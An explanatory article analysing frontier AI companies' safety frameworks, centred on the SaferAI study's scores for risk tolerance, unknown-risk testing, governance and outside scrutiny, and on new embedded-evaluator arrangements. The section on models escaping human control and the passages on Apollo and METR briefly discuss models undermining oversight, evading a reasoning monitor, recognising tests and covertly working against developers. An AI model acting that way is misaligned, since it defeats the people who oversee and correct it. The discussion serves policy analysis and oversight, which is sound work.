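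Even the detailed descriptions mostly cover protection for today's models, which defeats much of the purpose of an if-then rule. Amazon doesn't explain how its security would change once a model crossed a critical threshold. Anthropic gave precise requirements in six categories for its ASL-2 level, but mainly described goals and examples for ASL-3, the stricter level that already applied to its latest models.

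Only one of the 780 individual scores was 100%. Anthropic received it for its testing schedule, which required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. No other company set both kinds of trigger in this form. Anthropic received full marks even though it had made the schedule less demanding by lengthening the interval from the three months in its earlier policy.

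### Risks that are not on the list

Stelling and colleagues graded companies on whether they commit to looking for unknown risks before releasing a model, because a list of known dangers won't help much if a new model is dangerous in an unexpected way. Nine companies scored 0%, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other three scored 10% or less.

Those three earned their marks for brief remarks. Amazon scored 10% for saying that its network of expert testers helps it notice new capabilities early. G42 has regular simulations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks". None of them commits to searching for types of harm outside its existing categories.

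Ordinary safety testing starts with a definite question, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and uses tasks designed to answer it. In open-ended testing, experts explore the model without a set list of tasks, looking for abilities or routes to harm that the company has overlooked. This may also change the company's view of a familiar danger. For instance, a model that can handle much longer inputs than its predecessor may manage tasks that the older model could not, so an earlier estimate of how much it could help an attacker may be too low.

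To score well, a company would have to commit to open-ended testing before releasing each frontier model, with one team of its own and one from outside. It would explain what expertise the testers have, how much time and access they get, and why that should be enough. It would also say that if the testers found a new route to harm, it would work out the steps involved, estimate how likely and severe the harm was, and update its other risk models where necessary. On using the findings of open-ended testing to revise risk models, Nvidia scored 10% and the other eleven companies scored 0%.

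Companies do slightly better after release. Meta scored 63% for monitoring new risks after release. It plans regular workshops with experts and is prepared to add new areas of risk and design tests for them. But it starts this process only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, which could be too late to catch a model that provides most of the help an attacker needs. Nine companies scored 10% or less for having a way to identify new risks after release.

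It seems possible to write such a commitment. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of catastrophic risk, and it acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. OpenAI later removed this. Anthropic described open-ended testing in published research in 2022, but received no credit because its framework doesn't commit the company to continuing it. The companies that scored zero haven't promised to look for unknown risks, though some may be looking anyway.

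### Models that escape human control

The other area with very low scores is protection against models that pursue their own aims. Blocking harmful requests does little if the danger comes from the model itself. A company needs evidence that a model capable of causing serious harm will not do so, either because it has no tendency to or because the company's controls would stop it. The median score for the methods that produce this evidence, which Stelling and colleagues call "assurance processes", was 6%. OpenAI scored highest with 30%, followed by Google DeepMind with 22% and Anthropic with 14%. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

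OpenAI lists five conditions that its safeguards should establish, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. These are useful goals, but OpenAI doesn't say how it would measure whether a model met them. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic still promised an "affirmative case", now for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but gave no plan for getting the evidence.

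Google DeepMind has a more concrete first step. Once a model can reason well enough to potentially undermine human control, the company thinks an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would be an effective safeguard. If a model becomes able to reason about undermining control without the monitor detecting it, more protection may be necessary. Google DeepMind says only that it is researching what that protection would be, so its framework has no specific measures for the most serious stage of the problem.

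In a better commitment, the company would first state the capability level at which it needs these methods. It would then set technical milestones, estimate when it must reach them given how fast its models are improving, and explain why it expects to be ready in time. It would also state the assumptions its methods depend on. Google DeepMind's monitor, for example, works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The company could test this assumption and decide in advance which results would make it stop relying on the monitor. More generally, it could test its methods by training models to misbehave and checking whether the methods detect the misbehavior.

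Frameworks contain little proof that very capable models are safe in this sense, partly because nobody yet knows how to prove it. But a company can write a research plan with milestones before it has solved the problem, and the highest score for credible plans was only 25%. This seems a more telling weakness than the lack of proof, because without a credible plan, outsiders can't judge whether the research is on track to be ready when the company needs it.

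### Combining the best of every framework

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54%, three times the median.

For example, two equally weighted criteria cover oversight by the board and by a body outside the board. OpenAI scored 90% on the first because its board has a safety committee, and 0% on the second. Anthropic scored 25% for its board and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI therefore averaged 45% and Anthropic 50%. A company with both OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust would average 83%.

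The study's abstract gives the ceiling as 51%, but the four dimensions average 54% when the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 39%, as in the detailed results. The difference seems to come from the summary using 28% for that dimension, which is OpenAI's score.

The argument based on this number goes roughly as follows:

1. For every practice that counts toward the 54%, at least one company has already included it in a framework.
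2. If a company has made a commitment, the commitment is feasible.
3. If it is feasible for one company, others can adopt it too, along with the rest.
4. Any of the twelve companies could therefore score 54% without inventing anything new.

An imaginary company that matched the best score on each criterion would still have gaps, because companies often got only partial marks. On three criteria every company scored 0%, so the imaginary company would too. One of these requires a promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

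A company's commitment to a measure is weaker evidence that the measure is feasible. The company may never have to keep its promise, or may not intend to. This is a particular concern when a company's models are less advanced. If a company is years away from building a model that could help with biological weapons, a strict rule for such models has almost no effect on it today. A company about to release one might have to delay a product. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility. They found that on 16 of the 65 criteria the highest score came from outside the "frontier five", their name for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

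Recalculating the ceiling from the published scores without the other seven companies, using the same weights, lowers it from 54% to about 48%. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone adopted the better of each other's commitments, each would score about 43%, well above what either scores now. Promises that are easy for less advanced developers to make therefore can't explain most of the gap between actual scores and the ceiling.

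The objection is stronger for governance, where leaving out the seven companies lowers the ceiling from 75% to about 61%. Much of the drop comes from excluding G42, the only company with a well-defined risk committee at management level, and some comes from excluding Microsoft and Nvidia. But some of the best practices outside the frontier five are not promises about distant models. Amazon's security measures, for example, largely describe systems it already uses.

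Anthropic and OpenAI, like less advanced companies, can easily make strict commitments about capabilities they don't expect to reach for some time. Comparing only leading developers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Showing that a commitment is workable would require evidence that a company has kept it when doing so meant giving something up.

One company also might not be able to adopt all the best practices together. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions about risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made them. Each arrangement earned high marks on some criterion, but a company that wanted both would have to choose who makes the final decision. A measure that works at a cloud provider also might not work at a smaller laboratory, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practices might not transfer.

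The ceiling may be too low in one respect, because it counts only the graded versions of the frameworks and so leaves out OpenAI's earlier commitment to search for unknown risks. The argument best supports the claim that companies could publish much stronger frameworks using commitments that they or their competitors have already put in writing. It is weaker evidence of how much safer the companies would become.

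### Known practices and missing methods

The gap between the median score and the peer ceiling is much larger in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, than in risk analysis and evaluation, where the median is 17% and the ceiling is only 39%. Risk analysis and evaluation includes setting an acceptable level of risk and measuring whether a model stays within it.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that these numbers reflect two separate problems. In governance, the problem may be that AI companies have not adopted practices they could copy from banks, airlines and nuclear operators, which have long had risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal auditors. Risk analysis may need new methods, because nobody has yet developed good ways to calculate the risk from a frontier model or to show that a given safeguard reduces it enough.

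The detailed scores offer some support for this. On nine criteria, no company scored above 10%. Five of these are in risk analysis and none are in governance. Among the safeguards, there was a similar contrast between the best score for protecting a model from theft (74%), where companies could draw on decades of experience in computer security, and the best score for preventing misuse after release (40%), where they had much less to draw on.

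But copying governance from other industries must be harder than it sounds. Microsoft and Amazon are large companies with established corporate controls, and they scored only 25% and 21% on governance, below Anthropic, OpenAI and G42. Perhaps the usual arrangements don't suit frontier AI well, or perhaps these companies never described their existing arrangements in their frameworks. In the second case, they could solve part of the adoption problem by writing down what they already do. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median, so being at the forefront of AI development doesn't seem to lead to better governance either.

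Companies could have raised some of their low scores in risk analysis without better scientific methods. Calculating the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe is very hard, but a company can choose the highest probability it is willing to accept before it has a reliable way to measure the risk. Asking regulators or the public what they would accept requires even less new science. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, with 10%, for saying that it takes into account research and discussions within the industry.

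## Risk tolerance: how much danger is acceptable?

A risk tolerance is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be over a given period. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the SaferAI study's criteria, describes two forms. The preferred form gives numbers for both the size of the harm and its probability, such as less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in economic damage. If the size is hard to measure, a company can describe the event in words and give a number only for its probability. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

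Safety frameworks contain other statements that are easy to mistake for a tolerance. The examples in this table are invented.

| Statement | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a catastrophe | How bad a harm must be to count | A cyberattack that costs $500 million or more |
| Risk tolerance | How likely that harm may be | At most a 1% chance a year that the company's models enable such an attack |
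| Capability threshold | What a model can do when stronger safeguards become necessary | The model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks |
| Safeguard target | How well those safeguards must work | Expert testers get past them in at most 2% of attempts |

Only a risk tolerance limits the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which calls tolerances "risk thresholds", points out that the danger depends on a model's capabilities and also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore pose very different risks.

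A usable tolerance also needs to specify the period and the risks it covers. Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies, but that period would miss a biological weapon that took several years to build. Limits on separate risks also add up. A company that accepted a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of five independent areas would be accepting almost 5% overall. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total.

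### An invented example

Suppose a company adopts the tolerance in the table. Its key risk indicator is the share of hacking tasks a model can solve, and its experts believe a model that solves 60% could give a competent criminal group the help it needs for a $500 million attack.

The company first estimates the risk without safeguards. It expects 20 groups a year to try, each with a 1% chance of succeeding because of the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is far above the tolerance.

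If safeguards let through 5% of the groups, the risk would fall to about 1%, with no room for error. The company therefore decides that the safeguards may let through no more than 2%, which brings the risk down to about 0.4%. This becomes the target for its key control indicator. To measure the rate, the company hires experts to imitate criminal groups and counts how often they get the help they want. It would need about 150 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses development until they improve.

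Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard target determines the third. With a tolerance of 0.1%, for instance, the same model would need safeguards that let through only 0.5% of the groups. Campos and colleagues think developers have less choice in practice, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks and a developer can mainly control how capable its models become.

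The calculation leaves out theft of the model. A stolen copy might have no safeguards, so the company would need a separate security target and would have to reserve part of its 1% for this risk. Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget that a company divides among different dangers.

The company would also need experts to supply most of the inputs. Campos and colleagues suggest asking these experts which tasks a model would have to perform to give a criminal group a 10-percentage-point better chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. A test built from those tasks would have a clearer practical meaning than an ordinary benchmark score.

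### What the companies wrote

None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study stated a tolerance in either form. xAI gave the clearest figures for severity. Its framework concerns misuse that causes more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute credits xAI with quantifying catastrophic misuse in its comparison of the 2025 frameworks. But xAI did not say what probability of such an event it would accept, so readers can't tell whether it would release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to one, or a one-in-ten chance. It also set no tolerance for loss of control, one of the two main risks in its framework.

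OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but the company gave no probability either, so "sufficiently" has no definite meaning.

xAI's lower figures don't show that it is more cautious than OpenAI. A company that accepted a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster would be accepting an expected loss of $100 million a year. A company that accepted a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion disaster would be accepting a tenth of that.

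Meta listed catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent", including widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale fraud and scams. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score, 75%, for describing its risk tolerance in words, because it named outcomes for each area of risk. But Meta did not say how widespread the damage must be or what chance of it the company would accept, so its commitment to strive to prevent the damage is compatible with almost any remaining risk.

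Google DeepMind said its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither term. Some of this vagueness was new in version 3.0. For misalignment, the company called its thresholds exploratory and wrote, "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". This was candid, but it means the framework doesn't specify how much misalignment risk would be too much.

Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine companies scored below 10%. Stelling and colleagues gave 80% of the score to the tolerance itself, split equally among a description in words, a probability, and a full statement with numbers for both probability and severity. The remaining 20% was for consulting the public or regulators and for justifying any departure from other industries' norms. A company with a perfect description and nothing else could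 get only about 27%. Meta earned most of the marks available for a description in words but was still far from stating a tolerance.

Meta, OpenAI and Magic each received 10% on the criterion for probabilities, although none of them had stated any. Meta received credit for hoping to encourage research on the "quantification of risks and benefits", and OpenAI and Magic for partly quantifying severe harm.

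### Thresholds and safeguard targets

Without a risk tolerance, a company can't show that its other thresholds are strict enough. Most companies also left out numbers that would have made those thresholds easier to check.

| Company | Risk tolerance | Numerical capability thresholds | Numerical targets for misuse safeguards | Reasons why thresholds keep risk within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
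| Meta | 22% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 13% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 9% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 7% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 7% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 3% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

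Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 25%. Even a numerical threshold can be arbitrary. The 60% in the invented example is meaningful only because experts connected it to what a criminal group could do.

Risk can also rise without any change to the model. If 60 groups tried to misuse the invented company's model instead of 20, the risk with safeguards would be about 1.2%, above the tolerance. Stelling and colleagues therefore also wanted companies to monitor changes outside the model, but ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly for considering its own progress at accelerating AI research. Meta scored 25% for recognizing that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

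Several companies described what they wanted their safeguards against misuse to achieve. OpenAI scored 75% for aiming to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), detect harmful use, and limit some access to vetted users. Anthropic scored 50%. Its target at ASL-3 was that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. But no company scored above 10% for numerical targets, and ten scored zero. Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% and a refusal rate above 99% as examples of such targets.

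The absence of these targets is harder to excuse than the absence of a tolerance. A company can measure how often testers defeat its safeguards without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The result depends on the testers' skill and how long they have, but the company can specify both in advance.

Numerical targets were just as rare for security, although the best score was higher. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it linked its thresholds to RAND's security levels. Anthropic scored 10%, and the other ten companies scored zero.

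Google DeepMind also scored highest for explaining why its thresholds and safeguards belong together. For example, it recommended stronger security for a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research, arguing that the theft of such a model could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. This argument shows why the model needs more protection, but not whether the recommended level would be enough, which a company can't determine without setting a risk tolerance. Google DeepMind could therefore score 50% on this criterion and 4% for the tolerance itself.

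To get full marks, a company would have to justify each pairing step by step, with a stated level of confidence and preferably a safety margin. OpenAI and Meta received 25% for referring to safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) or to a focus on outcomes. Neither showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a limit.

### The case for a stated limit

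Campos and colleagues argue that a company that releases a powerful model without stating its risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but most outsiders can't see what it is. They also worry that risk could keep rising if models improve faster than safeguards and no fixed limit forces the company to stop. If the company published a numerical tolerance, any later decision to accept more risk would be visible.

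A limit can also protect a company from its own incentives. Once it has spent heavily on a model and set a launch date, almost any test result may start to look acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that deciding beforehand how much risk is too much leaves less room to rationalize a bad result. They also favor measuring different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets its biological and cybersecurity thresholds separately might be strict about one and lax about the other without realizing it. Comparable estimates would help it spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most.

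Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. For nuclear plants, the United Kingdom treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. AI companies could also use two limits if they found a single cutoff too crude.

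But AI companies can't simply copy the numbers. Maritime regulators, for example, looked to aviation to work out how much benefit should justify a given risk, and estimated the benefit from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because much of the value of a scientific advance may never reach the developer. Someone would have to decide how to weigh such benefits against possible deaths, and how cautious to be when both are uncertain.

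### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The main objection to tolerances is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. Koessler and colleagues support tolerances but treat this as the chief limitation of the approach. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

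The industry makes a similar argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) cited the "nascent understanding of AI risk" as one reason thresholds are hard to set. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) contrasted AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often base their estimates on how frequently components have failed. Estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and the numbers often come from experts' judgments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were all members of the forum at the time.

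Campos and colleagues describe their own pairing of a benchmark score with a security level as fictional, and they acknowledge that current methods make such links hard to establish. They still want developers to keep their risk estimates below the tolerance and to pause development if they cannot put the necessary controls in place.

Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates less weight. They recommend using a risk tolerance to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds, because model tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. A company could also compare its estimates with the tolerance directly. If an estimate exceeded the tolerance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop.

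The invented example shows why they hesitate. If each criminal group's chance of success were 5% instead of 1%, the risk with the same safeguards would be about 2%, twice the tolerance. Experts could easily disagree by that much. Under a strict rule, the release would depend on which figure the company chose, and a company eager to release would have a reason to choose 1%. Koessler and colleagues warn that tolerances may encourage artificially low estimates that look scientific. One remedy would be to have different people estimate how much a model helps with each step of an attack, such as planning, obtaining, producing, preparing and releasing a biological weapon. Regulators could also check the company's estimates or make their own.

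These problems are good reasons not to let one uncertain number decide everything, but weaker reasons to leave the tolerance unstated. If the invented company published its calculation, outside experts could argue that 1% was too optimistic and explain why. The company could then plan for 5%, which would require safeguards that let through no more than 1% of the groups instead of 2%. Those experts would have much less to examine if the company only promised to reduce risk "sufficiently".

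There is more agreement about who should ultimately set the limit. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. The Frontier Model Forum says the decision requires public discussion and input from many groups because it involves values as well as technical questions. For now, companies make this decision themselves whenever they release a model. Both groups of researchers therefore want companies to state their tolerances now, and Campos and colleagues want them to consult the public first.

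### Risk Reports in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on arguments than on detailed thresholds set in advance. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendation does not quantify "significantly", but the policy does set a numerical capability threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

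Anthropic also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the overall level of risk and explain why the company does or doesn't believe a model's benefits justify it. Earlier capability reports focused more narrowly on what a model could do, so the Risk Reports bring Anthropic closer to addressing how much risk is acceptable.

However, weighing risks against benefits doesn't set a fixed limit, because the acceptable risk grows with the expected benefits. The company also estimates both while it has a commercial interest in going ahead. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating, before it trains a model, the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept and the benefits that would justify it. Each Risk Report could then compare the latest estimate, including its uncertainty, with that limit.

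The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that the leading companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. Measurable thresholds would make it easier to tell when a company has to act, but a company could adopt them without disclosing how much risk it is willing to accept.

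## External scrutiny: can anyone outside check?

Even a company with measurable thresholds usually does the measuring itself. It might report that a model solved 55% of a set of hacking tasks, when 60% would have triggered stricter safeguards. A reader can't tell from this whether the tasks were suitable, whether the testers got the model's best performance, or whether the company left out a higher score.

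Outsiders can check a company's safety work in four ways. Suppose the invented company with the 1% risk tolerance promises to test its safeguards with 150 simulated attacks. Experts could review the framework's design and argue that its target of stopping 98% of criminal groups is too low. Auditors could confirm that the company ran all 150 attacks. Outside testers could attack the safeguards themselves. The company could also publish its results so that anyone could look for problems. These checks can't replace one another, since auditors may confirm that a company faithfully carried out a useless test, and outside testers may find a serious flaw but have no right to tell anyone.

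| Outside check | Question it answers | Rubrics that reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the design | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Alaga and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues, for parts such as risk models and test methods |
| Audit of compliance | Did the company do what it promised? | Alaga and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues |
| Outside testing | Do independent testers reach the same results? | Stelling and colleagues |
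| Publication of results | Can everyone else see what the tests found? | Titus; Stelling and colleagues |

The SaferAI study is the broadest, but its scoring gives little weight to outside scrutiny. External audit makes up 2.5% of the overall score, and four criteria on whether outsiders review or repeat the company's tests make up another 4.5%.

### Promises to let outsiders in

G42 received the highest score for external audit, 90%. It promises "annual external audits to verify compliance" and says it will get outside advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic scored 75% for a third-party review about once a year, but version 2.2 of its policy limited this to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50%. It requires outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows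 the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10% for saying they might involve outside experts.

G42's score of 90% looks generous. The graders gave its internal audits only 25%, partly because they check compliance rather than whether safeguards work, and its external audits also check compliance. The promise of expert advice may explain some of the difference. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is another reason to treat the score with some caution.

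| Company | External audit | Outside review of capability-test methods | Outside repetition of capability tests | Sharing test results | Promise not to interfere with outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| G42 | 90% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
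| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 0% |
| Amazon | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

No company scored above 25% for outside review of its capability-test methods. A company earns full marks if independent experts review those methods and it explains how it chose the experts and ensured their independence. Without such a review, the company alone decides how demanding its tests should be. OpenAI scored 50% for outside review of how it monitors its safeguards, but its firm commitments covered only security.

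The rubric also lets companies keep their safeguards largely secret and still score well, if they let qualified outsiders check everything. If outside verification of a company's security earns a higher mark than the company's own description and proof, the higher mark replaces the marks for those. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. None of the twelve companies gained from this, because none scored above 25% for either kind of verification.

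Six companies scored at least 50% for sharing their own results, but only Anthropic reached 50% for letting outsiders repeat its capability tests. Anthropic promised summaries to the public and its staff, and reports to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, but only for major deployments. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to inform government authorities about certain dangerous models but didn't commit to publishing its results.

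A promise to publish is easier to check than the others because anyone can see when a company breaks it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for safety results, despite having committed to share those results. But a published summary contains only what the company chose to test and report.

The last column of the table is therefore the most troubling. A framework scores there only if it promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently, and none of the twelve does. A company could invite testers in, stop them from publishing an unwelcome result, and still keep every promise in its framework. The rubric gives companies little reason to fix this, because full marks in this column would raise the overall score by only about 0.2 percentage points.

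### Passing a review with too much risk

A company could pass the kind of procedural review that Anthropic promised even if its risk were still too high. Suppose all 150 of the invented company's simulated attacks fail, and the company concludes that its safeguards meet the target and releases the model.

But the testers were much less skilled than real criminals, who get through 20% of the time. By the company's own figures, 20 groups try each year, and each group that gets through has a 1% chance of success. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack is therefore about 4%, four times what the company said it would accept. A reviewer who checked only procedure would still pass the company, because it ran the right number of attempts, recorded the results and obtained the necessary signatures.

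Such a review can uncover more when the framework is precise. If this company's framework had specified how experienced testers must be and how long they must spend on each attempt, the reviewer could have reported a violation. With a standard as loose as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", a reviewer can confirm only that someone judged the safeguards sufficient.

Procedural reviews would still catch a skipped test or an unauthorized release, and two reviewers who look at the same records will probably agree. Reviewing outcomes requires more technical skill and much more access. Without a stated risk tolerance, reviewers would also have to supply their own standard, and a company that disliked the verdict could dispute it.

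Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by promising an audit, then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence. Their method can't detect this because the grade depends on the promise.

### From procedures to Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came out too late for the SaferAI study, introduced external review of the company's Risk Reports. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review these reports and publicly assess the company's reasoning, analysis and decisions. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who should know AI safety research well, have reasons to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions. In February 2026 the company said that its current models did not require such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

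In May, METR (2026) published one of the early outside reviews, which covered the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR released both its original review and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its assessment had changed during its exchange with the company.

A procedural check would miss much of what a later review found. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the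 risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reviewers found that the conclusion of Anthropic's report rested on the model's limited abilities, which offer less reassurance with each more capable successor. A review that checked only procedure could have recorded that Anthropic had produced the report without finding this weakness.

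Jurkovic and colleagues' own review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they didn't change their conclusions during its publication review. But a veto can still distort the public record, because readers might never hear about the reviews a company blocked.

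### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why such testing is no longer enough. A model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and controls. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

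Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its review under the older terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

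OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

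The terms differ in ways that affect what the public can learn.

| Evaluator | Access | Who publishes | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review of the Risk Report | Internal Risk Report only | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Any part of the review |
| METR at Anthropic, new arrangement | Employee-like | METR, with no company veto | Non-public information |
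| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff for four months | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | Transluce, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of such an agreement. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because these may include the company's most capable systems. But it will give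 its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management won't be the only people to see them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from office rumor, but a worried employee's account may never become public. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

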